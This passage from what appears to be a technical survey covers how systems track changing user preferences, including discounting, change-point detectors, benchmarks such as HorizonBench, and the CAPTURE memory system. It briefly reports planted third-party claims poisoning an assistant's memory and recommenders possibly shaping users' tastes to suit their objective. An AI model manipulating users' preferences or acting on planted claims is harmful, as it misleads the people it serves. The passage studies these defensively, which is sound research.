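In the other family of models, g is constant between change points and jumps to a new value at each one. The methods for fixed preferences apply between change points. Such a model represents a gradual change as a series of jumps, at dates when nothing in particular happened. A wandering model instead spreads a sudden jump over many steps.

### Forgetting old choices

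A simpler approach is to estimate the preference as if it were fixed, but let old choices count for less. A sliding window keeps only the latest choices, say the last 20. Discounting keeps every choice but multiplies its weight by a factor γ, slightly below 1, each time a new one arrives. When γ is 0.95, a choice made 14 choices ago has about half the weight of the latest one. Once the Kalman filter's gain has settled at k, its estimate is also a discounted average of past ratings, with γ equal to 1 − k.

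Irurozki and colleagues calculate how quickly discounting recovers from a change. If two neighbouring options in the consensus swap places, the discounted average puts them in the new order once more than log_γ(0.5) rankings have arrived since the swap. By then, the rankings made after the change outweigh all those made before it. With γ at 0.95, this takes 14 rankings. A smaller γ gives a faster recovery but a noisier estimate, because fewer rankings carry much weight.

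The reader's estimate takes twice as long to fall below one half, because his new preference for clips is weaker than his old one for articles. If he had chosen articles 80% of the time for a long while and then switched to 40%, the average discounted estimate m choices later would be 0.4 + 0.4γ^m, which is below one half only when γ^m is less than 0.25.

| Discount factor γ | Choices before the average estimate favours clips | Standard error of the estimate, once settled at 40% |
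|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 14 | 0.11 |
| 0.95 | 28 | 0.08 |
| 0.99 | 138 | 0.03 |

With γ at 0.90, the estimate recovers quickly, but it will often show him preferring articles again when his preference hasn't changed. An estimate from a window of the last 19 choices is about equally noisy and takes 15 choices to favour clips. After 19 choices, the window contains none of the old ones, while discounting still gives them 14% of the total weight.

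Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, apply discounting to the training of chat assistants. They start from direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a language model on people's comparisons of replies without first fitting a separate reward function. DPO treats a reply's reward as

τ × ln(π(a|x) / π_ref(a|x))

up to a constant that cancels when two replies are compared. Here π(a|x) is the probability that the model being trained gives reply a to prompt x, π_ref(a|x) is the probability that the original model gives it, and τ sets the scale. A reply has a high reward if training has made it more likely. Putting these rewards into the logistic formula gives a probability P_i that a person would prefer the reply they did prefer in comparison i. Ordinary DPO minimises the sum of −ln(P_i). The new method, NS-DPO, minimises

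Σ −γ^(T − t_i − 1) × ln(P_i)

where t_i is the time of the comparison and T is the present. As γ approaches 1, this becomes ordinary DPO again. If people used to prefer short replies and now prefer long ones, ordinary DPO treats their old comparisons as noise and settles on some average of the two, whereas NS-DPO follows the recent comparisons.

To test the method, Son and colleagues simulated drift. They labelled earlier comparisons with one automatic judge and later ones with another, switching either suddenly or gradually. They also used the opinions of different groups of people to represent preferences at different times. They report that NS-DPO did significantly better than ordinary DPO when preferences drifted, and matched it when there was no drift.

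NS-DPO tracks the preferences in a dataset, which can shift without anyone changing their mind. Son and colleagues list changes in who answers the questions among the causes of drift. The method also discounts older data on a fixed schedule, whether or not preferences have changed. The model is not updated once it is in use, so the preferences it was fitted to grow older over time.

### Finding change points in a finished record

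A system with the full record of someone's choices can look for the dates that best divide the record into stretches of constant preferences. It fits separate utilities to each stretch and measures the fit by the sum of −ln(P) over the choices, as for the fixed model.

For the reader's 200 choices, a single stretch with a rate of 60% articles gives a sum of 134.6. Two stretches of 100, with rates of 80% and 40%, give 50.0 + 67.3 = 117.3. The split therefore improves the fit by 17.3. But splitting always improves the fit or leaves it unchanged, and cutting the record into runs of identical choices would make it perfect. Li, Wang and Rinaldo (2022), in *Detecting Abrupt Changes in Sequential Pairwise Comparison Data*, therefore charge a penalty λ for each stretch and choose the division that minimises

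Σ (misfit of each stretch) + λ × (number of stretches)

Any penalty below 17.3 leads to at least one split in the reader's record.

There are 2^199 ways to divide 200 choices into stretches, far too many to check one by one. Dynamic programming avoids this by solving the problem for short records first. Let F(t) be the lowest possible total for the first t choices, with F(0) = 0. The last stretch must begin just after some earlier choice s, so

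F(t) = the minimum, over all s below t, of F(s) + misfit of choices s + 1 to t + λ

The computer finds F for t = 1, 2, 3 and so on, reusing the values it has already found. For 200 choices, it needs to fit only 20,100 different stretches.

Li and colleagues prove that, with a suitable penalty, this method finds the right number of change points with high probability and places each one accurately relative to the time between changes. Their condition, for the case where any two of n items may be compared, is that Δκ² must be much larger than

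K n² ln(Tn) / p⁴

Δ is the shortest time between changes, κ is the size of the smallest change, K is the number of changes, T is the number of comparisons, and p is a lower limit on the chance that any item beats another. If changes are half as large, the condition requires at least four times as many comparisons between them. It is also much harder to meet when people nearly always reject some items. A developer can't use it to work out whether 100 choices are enough, because its constants are unspecified. The proof assumes that each comparison pairs two items at random, which isn't true in an app that picks what to show its users.

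*Change Point Detection in Pairwise Comparison Data with Covariates* (Han and Lee, 2024) derives the penalty from the length of the shortest description of the data. Each extra change point shortens the description of the choices, but the change point and the new preference that follows it must also be described. For the reader, a change point adds 7.9 to the description, in the same units as the misfit, and shortens the description of the choices by 17.3, so it is worth including.

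If his share of articles had fallen only from 80% to 60%, splitting the record at the hundredth choice would have raised the log-likelihood by just 4.8, and the method would probably have found no change. An ordinary comparison of the two periods would give a gap of 3.1 standard errors, and chance alone produces a gap at least that large about once in 500 times. The results differ mainly because the ordinary comparison assumes that someone picked the dividing date before looking at the choices. A method that searches for the date tries many possible splits, which makes it more likely to find a large gap by chance, so it needs stronger evidence.

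Han and Lee also let utilities depend on known features of the items, and speed up the search by discarding starting points that can no longer be the best. When they applied the method to NBA game results, the change points it found matched significant events in the league's history.

### Detecting a change as it happens

An app has to decide what to show next before the record of a person's choices is complete, so it needs an online detector. The detector updates a running score after every choice and reports a change when the score passes a threshold.

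The best-known detector is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954. It compares two rates, one for before the change and one for after. Each choice adds the logarithm of how much more probable that choice is under the new rate than under the old one, and the sum never goes below zero:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + ln(P_new(choice) / P_old(choice)))

The test for whether the reader has gone from 80% articles to 40% adds ln(0.4/0.8), or −0.69, to the sum for each article and ln(0.6/0.2), or +1.10, for each clip. While his rate is still 80%, the average contribution is −0.33, so the sum keeps returning to zero. After the change, the average is +0.38, so the sum tends to rise. Without the floor at zero, months of articles would push the sum far below zero, and it would take months of clips to bring it back.

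Suppose the alarm sounds when the sum reaches 4. At 0.38 per choice, this takes roughly 10 or 11 choices after the change. A general theorem guarantees that false alarms come on average no more often than once in e^4 choices, or about 55. The guarantee is cautious. Adding up the probabilities of all the possible sequences of choices gives an average of about 320 choices between false alarms. The same calculation for other thresholds shows the trade-off:

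| Threshold | Guaranteed average number of choices before a false alarm | Actual average before a false alarm | Average number of choices to detect the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 29 | 4.4 |
| 4 | 55 | 320 | 9.9 |
| 6 | 403 | 2,500 | 15.1 |

Lowering the threshold from 4 to 2 detects the change five or six choices sooner, but makes false alarms 11 times as frequent. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the app does after an alarm. A false alarm does little harm if the app only offers a more even mix of articles and clips for a day, but much more harm if it deletes the reader's history. False alarms also add up across many users. With a million readers who each make ten choices a day and whose preferences never change, a threshold of 4 would produce about 31,000 false alarms a day, and even a threshold of 6 would produce about 4,000.

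These figures assume that the choices are independent. Four clips in a row bring the sum to 4.4, so if the reader sometimes watches clips for a whole evening, nearly every such evening will set off the alarm. CUSUM also has to be set up to look for a specific change. If his share of articles fell only to 60%, the sum would climb by 0.02 per choice on average and reach 4 mostly by chance, after about 30 choices.

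ADWIN, or adaptive windowing, which Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà published in 2007, doesn't need the two rates in advance. It keeps a window of recent choices and tries every way of cutting it into an older and a newer part. If the two parts' averages differ by more than

√( ½ × (1/n_old + 1/n_new) × ln(4n/δ) )

it drops the older part. Here n_old and n_new are the numbers of choices in the two parts, n is their total, and δ limits the chance of a false cut at any one step. The window therefore grows while the preference is stable and shrinks after a change. This flexibility makes it slower. With δ at 0.05 and 100 old choices at 80% articles, ADWIN would need about 42 choices at the new rate of 40% to make the cut, four times as many as CUSUM with a threshold of 4.

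Neither method keeps track of how likely it is that a change has happened. Ryan Adams and David MacKay proposed a method in 2007 that does, called Bayesian online change-point detection. It maintains a probability for every possible "run length", meaning the number of choices since the last change. When a new choice arrives, the system works out how well each run length predicted it. It then multiplies each run length's probability by that figure and divides the result between two possibilities, that the run continues and that a new run begins:

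run continues: P(run length r) × P(choice given that run) × (1 − H)

new run begins: the sum over all r of P(run length r) × P(choice given that run) × H

H is the assumed chance of a change at each step. Finally, the system rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

Suppose H is 1/100 and the system starts each run by treating every rate of choosing articles as equally likely. The reader has picked 80 articles in 100 choices. If six of his next ten choices are clips, the odds are about 1 to 9 that his preference changed exactly at the hundredth choice rather than not at all. If 12 of his next 20 are clips, the odds are about 1.2 to 1, and counting the other possible dates makes a change more likely still. An app could use these probabilities to adjust what it shows gradually, without waiting for an alarm. But the probabilities depend on H, and few developers know how often their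 users' preferences change.

These detectors all estimate when the statistics of behaviour changed, but none identifies the cause. An investigator who knows the date may find that the app changed its ranking that day, but other things changed that day too. Separating a system's influence from other causes requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without it.

### Relearning a preference after a change

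After a system detects a change, it has to learn the new preference, and what it learned before can interfere. Researchers have mostly studied this with simulated drift, because they need to know the new preference to judge whether a system has learned it.

In active learning, a system can learn a person's preference faster by asking them to compare whichever two options should reveal most about it, given their previous answers. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) tests what happens to this method when preferences change partway through the questions. The paper simulates people making moral judgements, such as which of two patients should receive a kidney. After some number of comparisons, the simulated people switch to a simpler rule, a more complex one, or entirely different values.

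Keswani and colleagues compared two forms of active learning with asking questions at random. When the options had few features, a Bayesian form of active learning recovered from all three kinds of change and soon became more accurate than random questions. But when there were many features and the change was drastic, both forms did about as well as random questions or worse, because they chose each question based on answers that no longer applied. For example, if someone used to decide by life expectancy and now decides by time on the waiting list, questions meant to measure exactly how much life expectancy matters to them are a poor way to discover the change.

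Two tests from 2026 study systems that learn from how people react to what they are shown. In *PEARL*, Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy (2026) argue that windows and discounting lose too much of what a system has learned. Someone who used to like short answers and now likes detailed ones probably still wants accurate answers, so the system should discard what it learned about length and keep what it learned about accuracy.

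The method keeps a running average of its prediction errors for each user. After each rating, the new average is 30% of the old average plus 70% of the latest error. When an error is larger than the user's average, the method raises its uncertainty about the features of the reply that caused the error and leaves its other estimates unchanged. It is then more likely to try replies whose ratings are uncertain, especially for users whose ratings it has been predicting badly.

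Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy tested this on PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people rated replies from 21 language models. The system saw four replies at a time, picked one and learned only that reply's rating. To simulate drift, the researchers first trained the system and then inverted all the ratings of some users, so that each one's favourite reply became their least favourite. These were the average ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1, after ten passes through the data:

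| Share of users inverted | PEARL | Learns, but always picks the predicted best reply | Stops learning after initial training | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.681 | 0.684 | 0.664 | 0.554 |
| 25% | 0.651 | 0.631 | 0.604 | 0.548 |
| 50% | 0.641 | 0.601 | 0.541 | 0.542 |
| 75% | 0.667 | 0.621 | 0.480 | 0.537 |

Whether a system kept learning made the largest difference. When three quarters of users had changed, a system that had stopped learning did worse than chance. When half had changed, PEARL beat the always-pick-the-best system by four points, 2.5 of which came from selective forgetting. In the same condition, the best sliding window scored only 0.560. A mild discount scored around 0.616, about the same as PEARL without selective forgetting, while a stronger discount did worse. How much forgetting everything equally hurts performance therefore depends a good deal on how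 fast a system forgets.

The advantage also took repetition to appear. The system went through the same conversations ten times, which would not happen with real users. On the first pass, PEARL had a clear lead, of 4.7 points, only when three quarters of the users were inverted. With half inverted, its 0.4-point lead was not statistically significant, and with a quarter inverted it was 1.3 points behind.

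The simulated drift doesn't match the paper's own argument very well either. Inverting all of someone's ratings reverses their taste for accuracy as well as for length, so the test covers a population in which some people change completely, but not people who change in only one respect. The claim that PEARL detects a change within one interaction also needs care. Its error average reacts that quickly because the latest error makes up 70% of it, so a single careless rating would move it as much as a real change.

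*PREFER*, by Roy, Capponi and Goyal (2026), simulates a slower change. The system summarises product reviews by choosing sentences that match the user's interests, which it represents as weights on ten aspects of a product. After each summary it receives one score. If the score is higher than usual, the system raises the weights of the aspects the summary emphasised:

new weight ∝ old weight × e^(η × (score − usual score) × share of the summary about that aspect)

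The number η sets the speed of learning. Suppose there are only two aspects, each with a weight of 0.5, and η is 1. If a summary is 80% about the first aspect and scores 0.2 above the usual level, that aspect's weight rises to 0.53.

In the drift test, Roy and colleagues moved a simulated user's interest from one aspect to another at a constant rate over a fixed period. PREFER has no change detector, and its estimates followed the true weights with a lag. A version that chose sentences partly at random gradually shifted its weight to the new interest. A version that always picked the highest-scoring sentences recovered much less, because it kept showing the user material about the old interest and so got little evidence about the new one. Even a perfect change detector would leave this problem in place, since it would signal that the user's interest had changed but not what it had changed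 to.

PREFER's learning speed also falls over time, roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of summaries. This suits a fixed preference, because later scores should then cause smaller corrections. But when interests change, the system adapts most slowly for the people who have used it longest. Roy and colleagues ran a study with 61 participants, who preferred summaries tailored to a given scenario over generic ones in 69.9% of comparisons. The scenarios were fixed, though, so the study did not test how well PREFER tracks changing preferences.

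## How well current assistants notice that a user has changed

A recommender has to detect a change from a person's choices, and even a fast change-point method needs several choices to do so. A chat assistant can also learn the cause of a change from the user's messages. If a user mentions that she has just become a chief executive, the assistant has reason, even before she makes any new choices, to suspect that her preferences have changed.

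### How often life events change preferences

*HorizonBench* followed 160 people for 13 weeks. Participants completed seven surveys about two weeks apart, and each time they rated 52 everyday preferences on a seven-point scale. They also described something new they planned to do in the next two weeks, then picked and rated six preferences it might affect. In the next survey, they reported whether they had done it and rated the six again. The surveys produced 83,024 ratings.

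The researchers counted an event as changing someone's preferences if two to five of the six ratings moved by at least three points. This happened after 17.5% of the 470 events that went ahead and had complete ratings (95% confidence interval 13.2% to 21.9%).

That figure depends heavily on the threshold. It would be 45.7% at two points and 6.6% at four. It is also unclear how much of the movement the events caused. People often give slightly different ratings on different days, and the calculation left out cancelled and delayed events, so it offers no comparison with people whose plans fell through. Nearly all the participants were under 40, and 87% worked in data annotation or AI training.

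Even at face value, a life event is weak evidence about any one preference. When an event counted as a change, 2.6 of the six ratings had moved on average, so these changes affected only about one in 13 of the preferences that people had linked to an event. An assistant that discarded everything it knew about a user after each event would mostly lose preferences that still held.

### A test with the old preference among the answers

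The researchers used these estimates to set how often and how far the preferences of 360 simulated users changed. Language models wrote six months of conversations for each user, about 4,300 turns on average. Each life event had a 15% chance of changing a group of related preferences. The user then mentioned the event without stating the new preferences, although later conversations sometimes revealed them.

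One simulated user runs a restaurant in Philadelphia. In September, after a breakup, she tells the assistant that she likes stories and imagery. By November, after several events including a fire at the restaurant, she prefers step-by-step plans. In December, just before a radio debate, she asks for a boost of confidence. The test offers five replies that all suit the moment. The correct one gives her three steps to follow, and one of the wrong ones tells the kind of story she used to like.

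*HorizonBench* contains 4,245 such questions, and 59% of them concern a preference that has changed. The researchers gave each candidate question to five models without the full history, and kept it only if all five answered wrongly. This removed questions that a model could answer without knowing the user. But it also favored questions whose correct reply models tend not to choose, so a model can score below the 20% expected from random guessing.

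The researchers tested 25 models: eight from OpenAI (up to GPT-5), nine Gemini models from Google (up to Gemini 3.1 Pro), and eight Claude models from Anthropic (up to Claude Opus 4.5). Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest, at 52.8%. The average score was 26.3%, and ten models scored below 20%.

All 25 models scored lower when the preference had changed, but the average difference was small (25.1% against 27.9%), so outdated preferences explain little of the low scores. If the models had spread their mistakes evenly over the four wrong replies, 25% would have gone to the old preference, and the actual average was 29.2%. Most of that excess came from the 981 questions written by OpenAI's o3, so the paper's claim that models tend to choose replies that fit outdated preferences rests largely on those questions. On them, 38.2% of mistakes went to the old preference, compared with 25.7% and 24.6% on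 the questions written by the other two models.

The researchers also built an easier set from questions that at least three of the five filter models had answered wrongly. Claude Opus 4.5 got 73.7% of these right. Across the 25 models, an average of 54.3% of mistakes were replies that fit the user's old preference. The strict filter may favour questions with several tempting wrong replies, which would spread the mistakes among them. The gap between 52.8% on the strict set and 73.7% on the easier one shows how much a score depends on the filter, so neither score is an estimate of how often an assistant would misjudge a real user.

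Newer models have been tested on only 200 questions about changed preferences, on which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 28.5% and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 63.5%. The paper used Claude Opus 4.6 only as one of the filters, so it has no score for any Claude model after Opus 4.5.

### Remembering the old preference and inferring the new one

The researchers used the same 200 questions to find out why models fail. They cut each history down to the conversations that showed the old preference, the one that mentioned the life event, and any that later showed the new preference. In another version, they added one sentence in which the user stated the change.

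| What the model read | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 28.5% | 63.5% |
| Relevant conversations only | 27.0% | 58.0% |
| Relevant conversations and a sentence stating the change | 49.0% | 69.0% |

Shortening the history from about 117,000 tokens (words or parts of words) to about 5,300 did not help, so finding the evidence was not the models' main difficulty. Adding one sentence that stated the change explicitly helped considerably. GPT-6 Astra gained 16.9 points from a paraphrase that never named the new preference but nothing from a sentence about clearing out an email inbox, so it had evidently failed to infer the change from the event.

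The case is weaker for Gemini 4 Argon, which gained 6.7 points from the paraphrase and 4.6 from the irrelevant sentence. Both sentences mentioned the life event again, so some of its improvement may have come from the reminder.

GPT-6 Astra was wrong half the time even when the change was stated explicitly. Yet when it was shown a single reply in isolation, it identified which preference the reply matched in about 82% of cases. It may have chosen the reply that seemed best for the situation rather than the one this user would like, and the filter selects questions on which that approach fails. The low scores therefore probably reflect both a failure to infer the new preference and a failure to act on it.

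Unclear questions don't seem to be the main cause of the models' low scores. The researchers showed three people the old preference and the user's messages about the event, and asked them to choose the new preference from five options. A majority chose the intended one on 52 of 60 questions. On the 42 questions where all three people chose it, the 25 models averaged only 29.9%. But the people had an easier task, because they chose between named preferences and did not have to read six months of conversation.

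Many assistants search a user's history for a few useful passages instead of rereading all of it. When the researchers replaced the full history with ten selected turns, Claude Opus 4.5's score on changed preferences fell from 52.1% to between 40.3% and 42.8%, depending on the selection method. Search methods look for passages that resemble the question, so they can miss a relevant message about a restaurant fire when the user makes a request for confidence. A standard keyword search found the conversation about the relevant event for 18.5% of questions, while picking the same number of turns at random would have found it for 22.1%.

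Other assistants keep notes. With Mem0, a system that writes memories as conversations arrive, GPT-4.1 scored 19.9%, compared with 19.3% when it read the full history. Because GPT-4.1 did no better than chance even with the full history, this comparison is a weak test of the notes. In a more informative test, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon wrote their own notes on the relevant conversations, with instructions to record any preference that had changed. They scored 21.5% and 42.0% when answering from these notes, down from 27.0% and 58.0% when they read the conversations directly. If a model misses what an event implies while writing its notes, it may leave out details it needs to answer later.

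### Telling a change of mind from its lookalikes

An assistant can also be too quick to conclude that a user has changed. Suppose it has noted that an engineer likes detailed explanations, and then reads that she wants short summaries with no code. She may have moved into management, but she may also want brevity only for team meetings, or be making a sarcastic remark about a long answer. Someone else may have written the sentence, because assistants also read material from third parties, who can plant false claims about what a user wants. *CAPTURE* (Hossain, Shayoni and Morol, 2026) presents a memory system designed to distinguish these cases.

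A simple system might judge a claim by its source and by how long ago the user last confirmed the old preference. Hossain and colleagues prove that any rule using only these two features satisfies

share of planted claims accepted + share of genuine changes rejected ≥ 1 − δ

where δ measures how well the two features distinguish genuine changes from planted claims. If δ is zero, they don't distinguish them at all, and a rule can only make fewer errors of one kind by making more of the other. In a test that paired similar genuine and planted claims, δ was about 0.34, so the two error rates had to add up to at least 66%. A rule that trusted only the user's own messages accepted 21% of the planted claims and rejected 46% of the genuine changes.

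CAPTURE also uses the history of the conversation, and stores what it learns in three layers. The stable layer holds values that change over months, the contextual layer holds preferences tied to a setting or project, and the transient layer holds goals for a single session. Its confidence in each entry fades in proportion to

e^(−γ × days since the last confirmation)

with γ set to 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5 for the three layers, and a learned factor adjusts the result. After nine days, the formula leaves 91% of the confidence in a stable preference, 41% in a contextual one and 1% in a transient one.

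When a claim arrives, the system can keep its old belief, add a new one, limit a belief to one context, revise it, hold the claim until more evidence appears, or ask the user. It replaces a stable preference only after at least two confident statements in separate sessions, or three in the same session. It drops a held claim after 14 days if nothing confirms it.

Hossain and colleagues tested the system on 480 simulated episodes. False updates in the table are changes the memory recorded because of sarcasm, a typo or weak evidence.

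| Type of memory | Genuine updates followed | False updates admitted | Planted claims that affected a reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favours recent evidence | 85.7% | 41.2% | 51.6% |
| Trusts only the user's own messages | 74.1% | 19.6% | 20.0% |
| Learned from the same examples, but without layers | 82.1% | 12.4% | 15.9% |
| CAPTURE | 83.5% | 8.9% | 11.5% |

Most of the improvement over the simple rules came from training on labelled examples, since the system without layers did nearly as well. Layers matter most when someone wants different things in different settings. In those cases, CAPTURE limited the preference to its setting 71% of the time, compared with 4% for a system that replaces each old preference with the new one. Its security results were weaker. When attackers adapted to it, planted claims affected 24.7% of replies, which was statistically indistinguishable from the 22.1% for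 the rule that trusted only the user's messages.

These episodes came from the same kind of generator as the training data, so the researchers also recruited 40 people. Each had four to six sessions over two to three weeks with an ordinary assistant that kept no memory. After each session, participants labelled every preference the software had extracted as genuine, temporary, specific to a context, or incorrect. The researchers then added planted claims to the recorded histories and ran each memory system on them. CAPTURE's replies beat those of an unpersonalised assistant in 67.5% of comparisons, compared with 63.0% for the system that replaces old preferences with new ones. Participants rated CAPTURE's replies 4.1 out of 5 and the other system's 3.8.

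The margin between the two systems was 4.5 points, down from 5.4 in the simulated episodes, so the advantage largely carried over to real histories. But none of the participants used CAPTURE themselves. The researchers answered its questions from each participant's labels, so no participant could find a question annoying or answer it vaguely.

### When an assistant should ask

Hossain and colleagues also work out when a question is worth its cost. Let e be the chance that the assistant's best guess is wrong, κ the cost of interrupting the user, and ε the chance that the answer misleads. If the assistant would simply act on the answer, it should ask when

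e > κ + ε

If an interruption is a tenth as bad as a mistake and 8% of users' answers are misleading, the assistant should ask whenever it has more than an 18% chance of being wrong. This rule assumes that answers are equally reliable for every question, but they are probably less reliable for preferences that people have barely thought about.

CAPTURE applies the idea loosely. It asks a question when its uncertainty is roughly equal to an even split between three or four of its six possible actions. This threshold is meant to limit it to one question every 12 turns. In the simulated episodes, 79% of its questions were warranted, and it asked in 70% of the cases that called for one.

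Ordinary assistants ask users about their preferences much less often than people would like. Dey and colleagues' annotators wanted an assistant to check or hedge when a preference had become uncertain. The researchers tested whether eight models do this, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3 Pro and several small open models. They simulated 250 users in five languages, with 25,006 turns of conversation.

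The models first had to choose between four replies, two of which took an approach the annotators found acceptable. They chose an acceptable one 82.4% of the time when the preference was uncertain and 83.5% when the user had revised it. When they wrote their own replies, those figures fell to 36.9% and 47.9%. Most of their replies to uncertain preferences acted on the old preference. But when the researchers told the models which approach to take, they followed it on 95% of turns, so they could write suitable replies but often did not without that instruction.

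The scoring exaggerates this failure somewhat because it counts only the main approach of each reply. An assistant that recommends a savoury bakery and adds "or would you like something sweet today?" might fail, even though many users would be happy with that reply.

These models did far better at choosing replies than the models in *HorizonBench*, but the tasks were different. Dey and colleagues asked models to recognise that an old preference was no longer safe to act on, while *HorizonBench* required models to work out what had replaced it. Recognising that a preference is in doubt may well be easier, and if so, an assistant could ask the user for the new preference instead of inferring it. The added-sentence test suggests that an explicit answer would help, though GPT-6 Astra's 49% shows that an assistant can still fail to use it.

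Prompting didn't reliably get models to ask at the right times. Showing them examples of good replies raised the share of acceptable replies by 4.7 points for revised preferences but lowered it by 3.4 points for established preferences, because the models became more cautious in general. Giving the models the user's correct preference history had almost no effect.

Dey and colleagues could tell from the internal activity of four open models whether a preference was established, uncertain or revised, but altering this signal barely affected the replies. Training worked better. When they rewarded the models for internally representing the approach that people preferred in each situation, the share of acceptable approaches rose to 65.5%, compared with 55.5% after ordinary training and 48.0% before either kind of training.

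An assistant that asks only when it is unsure won't ask about a changed preference if its notes still give a clear answer. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Kate, who has told a robot that she likes tea when she is sleepy. She now prefers coffee, but the robot follows its notes and brings her tea without asking. It can learn of the change only when she corrects it.

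Liang and colleagues compared questions before acting with corrections afterwards. An agent built on GPT-4o learned the preferences of simulated users and took a test, and then the users' preferences changed. After a second period of learning, it took another test. These are its success rates on the two tests:

| Agent | Household tasks, before and after the change | Shopping, before and after the change |
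|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3%, 44.8% | 27.8%, 27.0% |
| Asks before acting | 54.1%, 35.7% | 34.4%, 56.0% |
| Learns from corrections | 67.9%, 68.3% | 38.9%, 66.9% |
| Does both | 70.5%, 68.8% | 41.3%, 70.3% |

In the household tasks, the agent that could learn preferences only by asking ended up doing worse than one with no memory. Once it was confident in its notes, it stopped asking and kept serving preferences that users no longer had. In the shopping tasks, it did much better than the agent with no memory, but corrections still helped a good deal.

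Their mathematical analysis explains why the two methods complement each other. Over T tasks, suppose that preferences change K times and that a fraction γ of tasks leave the agent in doubt. If it can ask k questions about each doubtful task, each with m equally informative answers, its expected number of mistakes is at most proportional to

K + γTm^(−k)

Each change causes about one mistake before the user's correction fixes the memory, and asking questions reduces the second term. With 1,000 tasks, five changes, and one four-way question on each of the 10% of tasks that are in doubt, the expression comes to 30. A second question on each of those tasks would reduce it to about 11.

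The first term depends on users correcting every mistake in a way that reveals what they want. The simulated shoppers always did this, because a program named the feature that had made the agent's choice wrong. A real customer may return the camera without explanation, or keep it and say nothing. An agent could also occasionally check a preference it has estimated with high confidence, but in the analysis it can ask only when it is uncertain. Such checks would have to be rare, since only 2% of the annotators in the study by Dey and colleagues chose a reply that double-checked an established preference.

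### How far simulated users can stand in for people

Simulated users suit comparisons in which only one thing varies. Adding a sentence to a conversation raised GPT-6 Astra's score by 22 points, which shows that the model had not drawn the conclusion on its own, even though the user was fictional. The four-phase test likewise shows a way an agent's memory can fail regardless of which drinks its users prefer.

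Simulations are much weaker evidence of how often assistants fail real people. *HorizonBench* takes only the frequency and size of changes from its human study. A language model decided which event would change which preference, including that the restaurant owner would come to prefer step-by-step plans. The annotators found most of these links plausible, but people may be wrong about how events change others. The ratings and written explanations from the 160 participants could help test such links.

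About three quarters of the events that prompt the simulated conversations involve emotional support, storytelling or romance. This is in line with data on how people use companion chatbots, but the results may also not apply to an assistant that mostly edits spreadsheets. The simulated users were designed not to announce their new preferences when they mention an event. Real users may announce a change more readily, making it easier to notice, or change for reasons they never mention, making it harder.

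In all of these simulations, the user changes according to a script, regardless of what the assistant says. A real assistant that soothes, advises or entertains someone for months may help cause the change it is trying to detect.

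## How a system's own influence is separated from other change

To find out whether a system helped cause a change in someone's preferences, researchers have to ask about something that never happened. How would this person's preferences have developed without the system? The system's influence at time t is

influence = preference at time t with the system − preference at time t without it

A system's influence is the difference between how a person's preferences changed with the system and how they would have changed without it. The system can estimate the first from the person's behaviour. Nobody can observe the second, which statisticians call a counterfactual, because the person did use the system. "Without it" is also vague, because the size of the influence depends on what the person would have done with the time instead.

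### What one recommender's log leaves open

The reading app's user went from choosing articles 80% of the time to choosing them 40% of the time. With his consistency set to 1, the gap between his utilities for articles and clips fell by 1.79. Suppose this took six months, and the app automatically played him 50 clips a month throughout. A simple model divides each month's fall into a part that would have happened anyway, a, and a part caused by each clip, b:

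monthly fall = a + b × clips played

The log gives only one equation, a + 50b = 0.30. It holds if b is zero and he was tiring of articles anyway. It also holds if a is zero and each clip lowered the gap by 0.006, or if a is −0.30 and b is 0.012, which would mean he would have come to like articles more without the clips. A longer log of the same kind would fit all three accounts equally well.

The log would be more useful if the number of clips had varied, but recommenders usually vary what they show in response to the user. If he picks more clips in March, the app plays more in April. The months with many clips are then those when his taste was already changing, so in a simple analysis the clips would appear to cause the change that led the app to play them. More generally, Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*,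 say that when a system keeps relearning from its users, it is difficult to know whether it has learned about them, they have changed, or it has taught them to behave in ways that suit its objective.

The app could solve this by varying the number of clips for reasons unrelated to the reader. If it randomly gave half its readers 25 clips a month and the other half 75, the difference between the two groups' average monthly falls, divided by 50, would estimate b. But this estimate is an average, and clips might give some readers a taste for clips while boring others. The experiment can't show whether clips changed a particular reader's preferences, because that reader can't go through the same six months twice with different numbers of clips.

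### Subtracting the recommender from the ratings

Researchers who have only a log must replace the missing variation with assumptions. Sinha, Gleich and Ramani (2017), in *Deconvolving Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, start from a table of ratings with a row for each user and a column for each item, and write it as a sum:

R_obs = R_true + R_recom

R_obs contains the observed ratings, and R_recom is the recommender's contribution. R_true is everything else, including the influence of friends and advertisements. Any observed table can be split in endless ways, so Sinha and colleagues make five assumptions:

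- The recommender predicts a user's rating of an item from that user's ratings of similar items, and some of those predictions enter the table as new ratings.
- Users accept recommendations with some probability, which can stand in for the unknown record of who accepted what.
- Each user's average rating, and the overall size of each item's ratings, are about the same in the observed and true tables.
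- Each further round of feedback matters less, by a constant factor α.
- The feedback is weak enough for the total effect of all the rounds to stay finite.

The rounds then form a geometric series that adds up to a simple expression. The method breaks the table into patterns of taste, such as a tendency for the same people to like several war films. If a pattern has strength σ_true without the recommender, its observed strength is

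σ_obs = σ_true / (1 − α σ_true²)

Solving this for σ_true recovers the original strength:

σ_true = −1 / (2α σ_obs) + √(1 / (4α² σ_obs²) + 1/α)

With α at 1, an observed strength of 2 shrinks to 0.78, while an observed strength of 0.5 shrinks to 0.41. The method reduces the strongest patterns most because this kind of recommender amplifies them most. But a pattern may also be strong because many people really share the taste, and the formula shrinks it just as much. Sinha and colleagues set α to 1 for all the real datasets because that gave the sharpest contrast, so the amount of influence they remove is partly their choice.

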